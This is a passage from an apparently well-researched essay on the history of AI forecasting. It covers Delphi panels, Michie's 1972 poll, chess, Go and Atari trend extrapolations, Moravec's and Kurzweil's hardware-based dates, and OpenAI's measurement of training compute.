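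The science panel also expected automatic translators, at a median date between 1971 and 1983, so two panels agreed on the same wrong forecast. They were not fully independent, because every respondent received copies of the questionnaires for all six panels. Repeated rounds did not always produce agreement. The middle half of the automation panel's answers about the link between brain and computer still ranged from 1985 to 2600.

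World population forecasts are easier to check because others have counted the population. The population panel's median for 2000 was 5.1 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The panel had deliberately forecast less growth than past trends implied. At the growth rate of the early 1960s, roughly 2% a year, the 3.1 billion people of 1963 would have become about 6.5 billion by 2000. A simple extrapolation would therefore have missed by less than half as much as the panel did.

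None of this shows that Delphi rounds make forecasts worse. Testing that would require comparing first and last answers with outcomes over many questions, and comparing both with a control group that answers repeatedly without feedback. Gordon and Helmer had no such group. They did not claim that their predictions were reliable, and they defended the method by arguing that most objections to it apply more strongly to casual guessing.

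### Michie's poll of 1972

Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, thought there was no objective basis for predicting how fast the field would develop, so for the time being one could only sample opinion. His 1973 article reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Respondents estimated how many years would pass before a computing system exhibited "intelligence at adult human level", choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50. They answered once, received no feedback and gave no probabilities.

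AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, has since found in archives that Michie distributed the questionnaire to the 67 people polled. He had already used it in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where ten men met to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. He gave each of them two copies, one for the first day and one for the last.

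Michie published the answers as a graph, and later authors disagree about what it shows. Müller and Bostrom give the numbers 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 for the five options and label them percentages, although they add up to only 62. Muehlhauser worked from a table of Michie's results in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). His figures agree fairly well with Müller and Bostrom's if theirs are numbers of people rather than percentages.

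| Answer | Müller and Bostrom's numbers | The same as shares of 62 | Muehlhauser's percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 18 | 29% | 27% |
| 50 years | 19 | 31% | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 25 | 40% | 42% |

The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding. Sixty replies divided into 16, 19 and 25 would give exactly those percentages, and Müller and Bostrom print two of these three numbers, so they almost certainly mistook counts for percentages. The first row still differs by two people, which may come from reading points off a graph. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives another total, 63 respondents. But on any of these counts, nearly three in ten expected human-level AI within 20 years, about three in ten chose 50 years, and four in ten expected it to take longer.

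Michie also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. He does not report how many people answered, and "substantial" could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. Most respondents also expected intelligent machines to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

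The Serbelloni group had discussed similar dangers in more detail. Its members worried that people would lose control of systems too complex to understand, and that countries would compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence. Yet they signed a conclusion that committed them to no action, and John McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". Powell considers this disingenuous, given how freely they had speculated. She thinks they were protecting their funding, which in Michie's case the Lighthill report was about to threaten, and that some also trusted AI itself to help solve the problems.

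### Asking about products

Firschein and colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, chose more concrete targets than adult human intelligence. They divided AI into areas, imagined products that might come from progress in each, and ran a Delphi study among AI experts. The experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and as a commercial version, and judged whether its applications and effects were possible and desirable.

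Asking for two dates separates technical ability from adoption, and it is easy to check whether a product is on sale. Firschein and colleagues thought that machines were still remote from the complexity of human thought, but according to Powell they also described a "strong mood of optimism". A researcher could hold both views, expecting useful products soon and general intelligence far in the future, and a poll about only one of these would give a misleading picture of that researcher's optimism.

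### Whether the early field was overoptimistic

Grace uses Michie's poll to challenge the belief that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI in about twenty years. The median answer in 1972 was 50 years, and almost all later surveys up to the time she wrote had medians of 30 to 40 years. The poll also has far more respondents than the rest of the early record. A collection of published predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, contains only eleven others from before 1980. If those predictions are more optimistic than the poll, Grace argues, they are the outliers. A poll also includes doubters, who may have had less reason to publish a date.

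The coarse answer options weaken the claim that respondents in 1972 were more cautious than those in later surveys. Grace points out that someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years might have ticked 50. Muehlhauser reads that answer as anything from 20 to 50 years. If the estimates of the 32% who chose it were spread evenly over that range, the overall median would be about 42 years, close to the later surveys.

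By the time of the 1972 poll, the ten years that Simon and Newell had allowed for a computer chess champion had run out, and researchers had seen machine translation fail. We can't tell from the poll what the same people would have answered in 1960. Grace accepts that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, and Gordon and Helmer's study suggests that others were also optimistic in 1964. Their automation panel, which was not made up of AI's founders, expected a machine with an IQ above 150 by the end of the century.

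Michie's sample also included people who worked close to AI but not in it, and he does not separate their answers from those of AI researchers. Some respondents were as hopeful as the field's founders. More than a quarter expected human-level intelligence by 1992, roughly the date I. J. Good had given in 1970 for his ultraintelligent machine.

The poll does support Grace's narrower point that by 1972 most computer scientists in and around AI did not expect human-level machines within twenty years. They were more cautious than Simon or Good, and when Grace wrote in 2015, nearly three quarters of the respondents could still have been right. But the fifty-year date passed in 2022 without a machine that could match an adult across the full range of intellectual work, so about six in ten had predicted one too early.

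## Extending trends in machine performance, from chess to Atari

Donald Michie polled opinion in 1972 because he saw no objective basis for predicting the pace of machine intelligence. Progress in chess was easier to forecast because programs played rated games. A forecaster could plot the best program's rating against the year and extend the line.

### The Elo rating

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system that chess federations use to rate players. It predicts a player's average score against an opponent from the gap between their ratings:

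E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

E is the expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and one rated 400 points below has 0.09. After each game the federation raises or lowers a player's rating in proportion to the gap between actual and expected score, so ratings settle at levels where average results match expected scores.

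Human chess ratings range from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Programs took about forty years to improve from beginner to world champion level, which gave observers a long time to measure their pace.

### The line to the world champion

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, credits Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig with the best-known success of this method. It reports that in the first edition of their textbook (1995), they plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the trend and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. This account is a footnote written 25 years later that gives no ratings or margin of error, so it is unclear how firmly Russell and Norvig committed to that year.

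They were also looking only two years ahead, and programs had already beaten grandmasters by then. *ComputerChess History*, in a passage apparently from about 1990, makes much the same prediction without a chart. It says that defeating Kasparov might take a few more years, but that people would inevitably have to concede.

Extrapolating from 1983 is a harder test. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (Ken R., 2010) reports that in that year Belle, created by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, became the first machine to earn a recognised Master rating, which starts at 2200 in the United States. The table draws a straight line from an earlier rating to Belle's 2200 and extends it to 2800, roughly Kasparov's rating in the 1990s.

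| Line starts at | Points gained per year to 1983 | Line reaches 2800 in |
|---|---|---|
| 800 in 1956 | 52 | 1995 |
| 1200 in 1956 | 37 | 1999 |
| 1400 in 1970 | 62 | 1993 |
| 2000 in 1980 | 67 | 1992 |

In the first row, programs gained 1,400 points in 27 years, or 52 a year. At that pace, the remaining 600 points would take 11.6 years.

The first two rows differ because nobody knows how good the earliest programs were. The figure of 800 comes from a chart in Moravec's *Robot* (1998), but AI Impacts found no transparent source for ratings that low, and other estimates for the 1950s and 1960s go up to 1200. That uncertainty alone moves the date by about four years. The 1980 rating comes from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She also reports a slower trend of about 40 points a year since 1960, which L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994 for the programmers' magazine Dr.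 Dobb's. Extending Belle's rating at that pace gives a date of 1998. If the champion were rated 2700 instead of 2800, all these dates would be two or three years earlier.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, so each of these trend lines gave a date within five years of the correct one, fourteen years in advance. To meet Simon and Newell's deadline of 1967, programs would have had to gain nearly 200 rating points a year.

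The ratings rose in a fairly straight line because of how chess programs search. A program looks ahead through a branching tree of possible moves, and by one estimate that Grace cites, looking one level deeper takes six times the speed. Thompson played versions of Belle against one another in the 1970s and found that each extra level added about 200 points to ratings between 1400 and 2000, and fewer above that. Multiplying a program's speed therefore adds points to its rating, and computer speed was growing exponentially.

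Moravec attributes most of the rise in chess ratings to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. That increase is about nine sixfold steps, which would add 1,800 points if every level added 200. His chart shows a rise of about 1,900. Since each level added less than 200 points above a rating of 2000, better programming must have supplied a good part of the rise. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in the 1997 match and Kasparov about two.

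Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov is a rough measure of when machines became as good as the world champion. Deep Blue won 3½–2½, under standard tournament time controls according to AI Impacts. A year earlier it had won the first game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. By Elo's formula, the 1997 score suggests a lead of about 60 points and the 1996 score a deficit of about 120, but six games between equal players could easily produce either result. A forecast of when a machine would beat the champion would have resolved in 1996 if it meant a single game and in 1997 if it meant a match. The date also depended on IBM, which had to keep paying for special hardware and persuade Kasparov to play.

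### Go and AlphaGo

Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The early evidence is poor, since programs seldom entered human tournaments. Some of it comes from the Ing challenges, which ran until 2000 and offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players when given extra stones. The smallest winning handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and did not fall over another three years.

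In March 2014 the Go program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Improving by one stone a year, programs would have matched such professionals in about 2018. Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* that year that beating a top professional without a handicap might take ten years, though he said he did not like making predictions. Both dates were too late. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

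The trend missed by about two years and Coulom by about eight. The trend's error was worse than those of the chess lines, though no larger in years, because the forecast looked only four years ahead. Programs gained four stones or more in the time the trend predicted for two. The answers about Go in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers concern a different target, which limits how many practice games the program may play.

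The old trend in Go reflected a period when both resources and new ideas arrived more slowly. Grace had noted in 2013 that individuals, pairs and university teams wrote most Go programs. DeepMind assigned a large team and Google's computers to the problem. It trained neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, first on records of expert games and then on games the program played against itself.

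### Grace's six domains

Game playing was one of six areas Grace examined for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wanted to know how quickly and smoothly algorithms improve, as a guide to how fast an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on algorithms. She gathered contest results, published records and charts from others' papers, and estimated how much algorithms contributed by subtracting the approximate effect of hardware from total progress.

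| Area | Measured progress | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding whether a logical formula can be true) | 5–15% a year in recent contests | Contests used fixed hardware |
| Game playing | Chess: about 50 Elo points a year. Go: about one stone a year | About half in both |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear; computing per record rose about ten-thousandfold |
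| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research (planning and scheduling) | Some solvers doubled in speed each year | Tests on modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

She estimated that, overall, gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which means algorithms accounted for a third to a half of total progress. Most curves were fairly smooth on a scale of years, which is encouraging for extrapolation.

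The estimate is rough, and Grace warns that the choice of examples can inflate it. Researchers tend to report the problems on which they have made progress. João Marques-Silva, for instance, collected satisfiability problems to show how fast solvers had advanced. One of them took solvers more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds by 2001. Performance on contest problems, which organisers choose before anyone knows the results, improved by only 5–15% a year. The physics figures come from a report that argued for more spending on simulation.

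Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, later surveyed algorithms much more widely and found that nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved, while a minority had improved far more than hardware had. Because progress was so uneven, the average rate of improvement in six areas is a poor guide to the rate in a seventh.

Grace's evidence from machine learning was her least reliable guide to later progress. She quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2012 that the best language and vision programs tended to plateau well below human ability, after which further gains were slow and difficult. Roger K. Moore, a speech researcher, thought in 2012 that transcription of conversation was levelling off at error rates of 20–50%. By 2016 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of about 6% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations.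 In an email Grace also quotes, Davis said that his impression came mostly from work on language, and he mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's startling recent success in image recognition as an exception. Neural networks like Hinton's soon ended the plateau in speech recognition too. AI Impacts now notes alongside Grace's results that machine learning has progressed faster since 2013.

### Brundage's Atari forecasts

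Forecasters could use game scores to measure these new systems. DeepMind tested its learning programs on several dozen old Atari video games and put the scores on a common scale, with 0% for random play and 100% for a professional games tester. Developers train a separate copy of the program on each game and use the median score across games to summarise how well the method works in general.

*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) is a rare example of an AI forecaster scoring his own predictions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, first tried extrapolation in April 2016, when he drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the best Atari results so far. In May he predicted that the best median score would be around 190–250% by the end of the year. In January 2017 he judged the forecast about right, since two new DeepMind results fell near the bottom and top of his range.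 A year later he described the best result of 2016 as about 150%, or about 250% if developers could adjust a program's settings for each game. The forecast was therefore right only if such adjustment was allowed, and he had not specified whether it was.

For 2017 he attached probabilities to his forecasts.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
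| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1500–4000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A program matches an earlier one's Atari score with 5% of the data | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Superhuman scores in Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
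| Superhuman score in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Impressive transfer of learning between tasks | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A top-three StarCraft program uses deep learning | 60% | No | 0.36 |

Brundage reports a Brier score of 0.22, but his calculation includes a twelfth forecast that he says he left out. Without it, the score is 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 he would have got by always answering 50%. The three forecasts of Atari scores, which he made by extending trends, average 0.12, and the other eight average 0.25. This supports his conclusion that simple extrapolation worked better for him than relying on his sense of which research topics were fashionable or on the views of a few optimistic experts. But there were only three such forecasts, and two of them depended on the same result.

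That result also came from much greater computing power. Ape-X reached a median of 434%, whereas the best system Brundage knew of using computing power comparable to 2016 levels reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher he consulted, thought none of the three score forecasts would have come true with equal computing power. Marking all three as failures would raise the overall Brier score to 0.30, worse than answering 50% every time. The forecasts were correct as worded, since Brundage had set no limit on computing power, but they are weaker evidence that he could predict progress in the methods themselves.

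All his misses overestimated progress, though several questions had no upper limit, so they could not have revealed an underestimate. One missed forecast was only slightly early, because OpenAI passed his threshold for Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. He had also given a 50% chance that an AI would beat a professional at StarCraft by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so that December, in matches the company announced the following month.

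### What a trend forecast needs

Different programs can be compared only on a stable scale, and even chess ratings are not perfectly stable. One list of chess programs cut the ratings of all its top entries by about 200 points in 2012, although programs do not get weaker with age. Another list moved to faster computers in 2008, just as a much stronger program took the lead, so the jump on its chart had two causes. Changing the unit can also change the apparent trend. Grace points out that a translation program's rise from 90% to 91% accuracy may matter more to its users than a rise from 30% to 31%, so gains that look smaller in percentage points may be larger in practice.

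The series must also be long enough to show a trend rather than a single year's gain. Researchers wrote the first sentence-parsing programs in the 1950s but left no accuracy figures on real text, and Grace found none from before 1989. In information extraction (pulling facts out of articles), a 1979 program got about 40% of its facts right, and programs of the early 2010s got somewhat over 60%. Davis warned that the two figures came from different tests and were not comparable.

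To predict when machines will match people, a forecaster also needs to know how well people perform. In chess, anyone could look up the champion's rating. The main annual contest in image recognition began in 2010, but researchers did not publish a careful estimate of human error on it until 2014, and programs beat that estimate the next year. Before 2012, few abilities besides chess and some other games offered all of this. Speech recognition came fairly close because it had regular government tests, but those tests kept switching to harder kinds of recordings.

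In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried to make more data available through its AI Progress Measurement Project. The project collected published results on many problems in vision, language, speech and games and plotted them by date in an open notebook, marking human performance where someone had measured it. It made no forecasts itself, but Brundage hoped people would use such collections to find out how predictable AI progress had been, which would let them put a score like his 0.22 in context.

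Since then, benchmarks have often become too easy before anyone could gather a long series of results. GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, appeared in November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered about 39% correctly, and people with or working towards doctorates in the relevant field answered about 65%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored such experts on the hardest subset, and by the end of 2025 leading models were getting more than 90% of that subset right. Forecasters had ten months of GPQA results before a model outscored the experts, whereas chess programs took four decades to go from beginner to champion.

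## Dating AI by computing power, from Moravec to "AI and Compute"

Chess ratings told forecasters how far programs were from the champion, but intelligence in general had no such scale. Anyone who wanted to extrapolate a date for human-level AI needed another series of measurements. The longest one available was the falling price of computing power, with the human brain as the level to reach. The argument has four steps:

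1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain.
2. Measure how quickly computing power per dollar has been growing.
3. Extend that trend to the year in which an affordable machine reaches the brain's figure.
4. Assume that suitable software will exist by about then.

The third step is simple arithmetic. If computing power per dollar doubles at a steady rate,

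years to wait = doubling time × log₂(required capacity / present capacity)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the required capacity divided by the current capacity. A machine with a thousandth of the required capacity needs about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes twenty years if capacity doubles every two years, and ten years if it doubles every year.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

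*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina fairly well, and Moravec and other roboticists had written vision programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the estimate for the whole brain is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

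Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The machine examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess it was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case their close match fits the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

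In a simplified model that he sent to a critic in 1998, Moravec assumed a baseline computer of 100 MIPS and a price of computing that halves every year. Reaching 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, would then take 19.9 doublings, or until about 2018. In the paper he allowed more time, predicting that home computers would reach that level before 2030.

Other ways of estimating the brain's computing power give very different figures. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and unusually regular, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He instead divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons, each linked to about 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. With 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

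Sandberg also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He took this to mean that Moravec's figure was too low, but a smaller ratio lowers the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, since one large neuron can do the work of many small ones. He conceded that the retina might be either more or less efficient than average brain tissue, so his figure could be too high or too low.

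The table applies the formula to this range of capacities, starting from 100 MIPS in 1998. It uses the doubling times Moravec gave for the late 1990s, the 1980s and the decades before that.

| Capacity required | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS | 2011 | 2018 | 2025 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |
| 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg) | 2025 | 2038 | 2051 |

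A hundredfold error in estimating the brain's capacity amounts to 6.6 doublings, which moves the date by only about seven years at the fastest pace and thirteen at the slowest. The doubling time affects the date more, since changing it from one year to two adds twenty years to Moravec's own estimate.

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of the later figure. It predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this capacity before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Raising the requirement tenfold barely changed the second date, because by 1998 Moravec believed that computing power was doubling every year. Had it still been doubling every two years, the pace he had assumed earlier, the change would have delayed that date by nearly seven years.

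### Kurzweil's earlier dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, but he expected affordable machines to match the brain sooner than Moravec did. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a $4,000 device would do so in 2019. In his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would do so by around 2020 and that the software for intelligence would be largely mastered by 2029.

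Starting from Moravec's 100 MIPS in 1998, computing power would have had to double about every nine months to reach Kurzweil's figure in 2019. Kurzweil believed that the doubling time was shrinking, from three years before 1950 to one year by the time he wrote. He attributed this to a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which biological evolution and technology both speed up because each advance helps produce the next. He expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2019 and new computing technologies, such as three-dimensional circuits, to continue the trend.

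Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029 and that a "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the 2045 date. Kurzweil put the combined capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, when each year's new computers would together have a billion times the power of all human brains. The computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double thirty times in about thirteen years, or about once every five months.

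AI Impacts did not see why the transformation should wait until new hardware exceeded all human brains by a factor of a billion, when Kurzweil expected it to match them more than a decade earlier. His date of 2045 therefore depends on both an extreme rate of growth and a threshold he chose without much explanation.

The hardware forecasts whose dates have passed, or whose targets already exist, can be checked only roughly, because modern chips are usually rated by arithmetic operations rather than MIPS.

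| Forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $5 million in 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | Possible by about 2020, with a graphics card |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Home computer | Before 2030 | A $1,600 graphics card came close in 2022 |
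| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $4,000 device | 2019 | Machines fell short by a factor of hundreds |

*Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold, but its example is an Apple desktop computer, and graphics cards gave more arithmetic for the money. Five of the best gaming cards of the time, which together cost roughly $4,000 in 1999 dollars, could do about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is about 1/300 of the speed Kurzweil predicted, a gap of eight doublings, so at one doubling every two years his date was about sixteen years too early.

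Moravec's predicted dates for hardware were good, though not entirely for the reasons he gave. Dan Clemmensen, one of his commentators, questioned the assumption that the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, and mentioned graphics chips, but thought the advantage might be fleeting. Graphics chips later supplied most of the cheap computing power in the table.

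### Whether software follows hardware

General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet AI's results disappointed its founders, which seemed to show that hardware was not the only obstacle. Moravec argued that AI researchers had not benefited from this growth. They began on some of the largest machines of the day, then had to share smaller budgets among more people, and their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. After that, the power available to each program doubled roughly every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec linked this increase to the appearance of programs that could read text and recognise speech, and robots that could drive across country.

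Hanson, an economist, asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anyone. If it depended on the typical one, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with the model that produced the date of 2018. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would finish in year 20. If funders kept ten of them and gave each a $10 million machine, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

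That answer is a significant concession, because if researchers need time to make discoveries, hardware alone does not determine the date. A forecaster must also estimate how much research is needed and how fast it can go. Hanson asked for an equation relating the rate of successful experiments to the number of researchers and the power of their machines, but Moravec had none. He accepted that a sudden large increase in computing power would expose other bottlenecks, but maintained that computing power determined the pace of progress in the conditions of 1998.

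Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition had improved with faster computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they seemed to need so much computing. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was the program's lack of knowledge, and evidence from chess could not show that faster machines would help with those. Moravec replied that Simon, Newell and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec expected a commercial robot industry to pay for much of the work.

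Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He proposed that scientists would get the software by scanning the brain in increasing detail, working out how its regions process information, and copying them. He argued that software would arrive in time because the resolution of scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, though a database can double in size without doubling scientists' understanding of the brain. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of software with that of hardware or measured it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

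The Foresight Institute, which promotes research on future technologies, describes another possibility in *Early retirement how soon*: that AI lacks some essential idea, and that progress could be sudden if researchers find it only after powerful computers have become cheap. In that case, the brain's computing capacity gives at most an earliest date for AI, and a forecaster cannot tell from hardware prices how much later it will come.

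Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1998 figure in the mid-2000s, but human-level AI did not follow. He had predicted its absence too, reasoning that nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. The episode therefore refutes only a version of the argument in which AI appears as soon as any powerful enough machine exists.

The later history of neural networks supports both sides. Types of network that researchers had studied for decades became far more capable with more computing power and data, much as Moravec expected. But they also depended on new designs and on collections of text and images that did not exist in 1998, and developers did not build them by the method Kurzweil had proposed, copying a scanned brain.

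Moravec expected robots to match people in the hardest skills, such as movement and social interaction, within about fifty years of 1998, not as soon as the hardware became cheap. That forecast is still open, as is Kurzweil's date of 2029, on which he made a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made so many predictions about life in 2009 and 2019 that other people could score his record. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he reviewed 108 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 89 "entirely correct". He considered another 13 essentially correct, which brought his count of successes to 102.

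Stuart Armstrong, who also studied other people's AI predictions, organised a more independent test in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the forums Less Wrong and Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them made 531 assessments in total. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so that nobody could choose the easy ones. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years by asking whether each statement was true by 2011, but he also told the volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt.

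He repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 assessors making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked them to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which moved many meetings and lessons online.

| Judgment | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
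| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The volunteers judged 42% of the ten-year predictions true or weakly true, but only 24% of the twenty-year ones. A separate group of volunteers, who could choose which of the 2009 statements to assess, put the ten-year share at 30%. Both groups' figures are far below the 94% Kurzweil gave himself.

These percentages measure his skill only roughly, because nobody knows what an ordinary forecaster would have scored in 1999. Some statements were much easier to get right than others. One volunteer marked as false a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but marked as true the next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Also, all five of the 2019 predictions that every assessor called false concerned lifelike virtual reality or touch at a distance, so one mistaken expectation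 counted against him several times.

Few of the statements concern human-level AI, so the scores are only indirect evidence about it. They suggest that Kurzweil was better at predicting that a technology would improve than when people would adopt it. A reader of Armstrong's results noted that several software forecasts, including those about speech recognition and the wide use of neural networks, came true only shortly before 2019. The reader also thought Kurzweil had generally done worse on hardware, where he relied most directly on his exponential curves.

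### OpenAI's measurement of training compute

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computing power it would take to run a mind. Moravec noted in 1998 that creating one might take more. He suggested that manufacturers could train a robot's programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, then copy the result into every robot they sold. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured training compute, the computing power used to create an AI system rather than run it.

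Training compute depends on how many chips developers use and for how long, as well as on each chip's speed. Amodei and Hernandez measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. They chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were published in enough detail to estimate how much. They based the trend on only 15 systems.

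The estimates in their chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, come from two methods. Where they could, they counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and of passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their peak. For AlexNet, Hinton's image recognition network of 2012, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the second, based on two graphics cards running for five or six days, gives 0.0058. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which matters little over a range of 300,000 times.

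That was the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017 that learned entirely by playing against itself. It equals about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. At a doubling every two years, the pace they gave for Moore's law, computing would have grown only sevenfold. (The first version of the article gave 3.5 months for the trend, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves its figures. It also used a Moore's law of 18 months, which would have meant a twelvefold rise.)

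Better chips explain only a small part of the increase. Most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Moravec's trend described how much computing power a fixed sum of money could buy, but the OpenAI trend also included rapid growth in spending.

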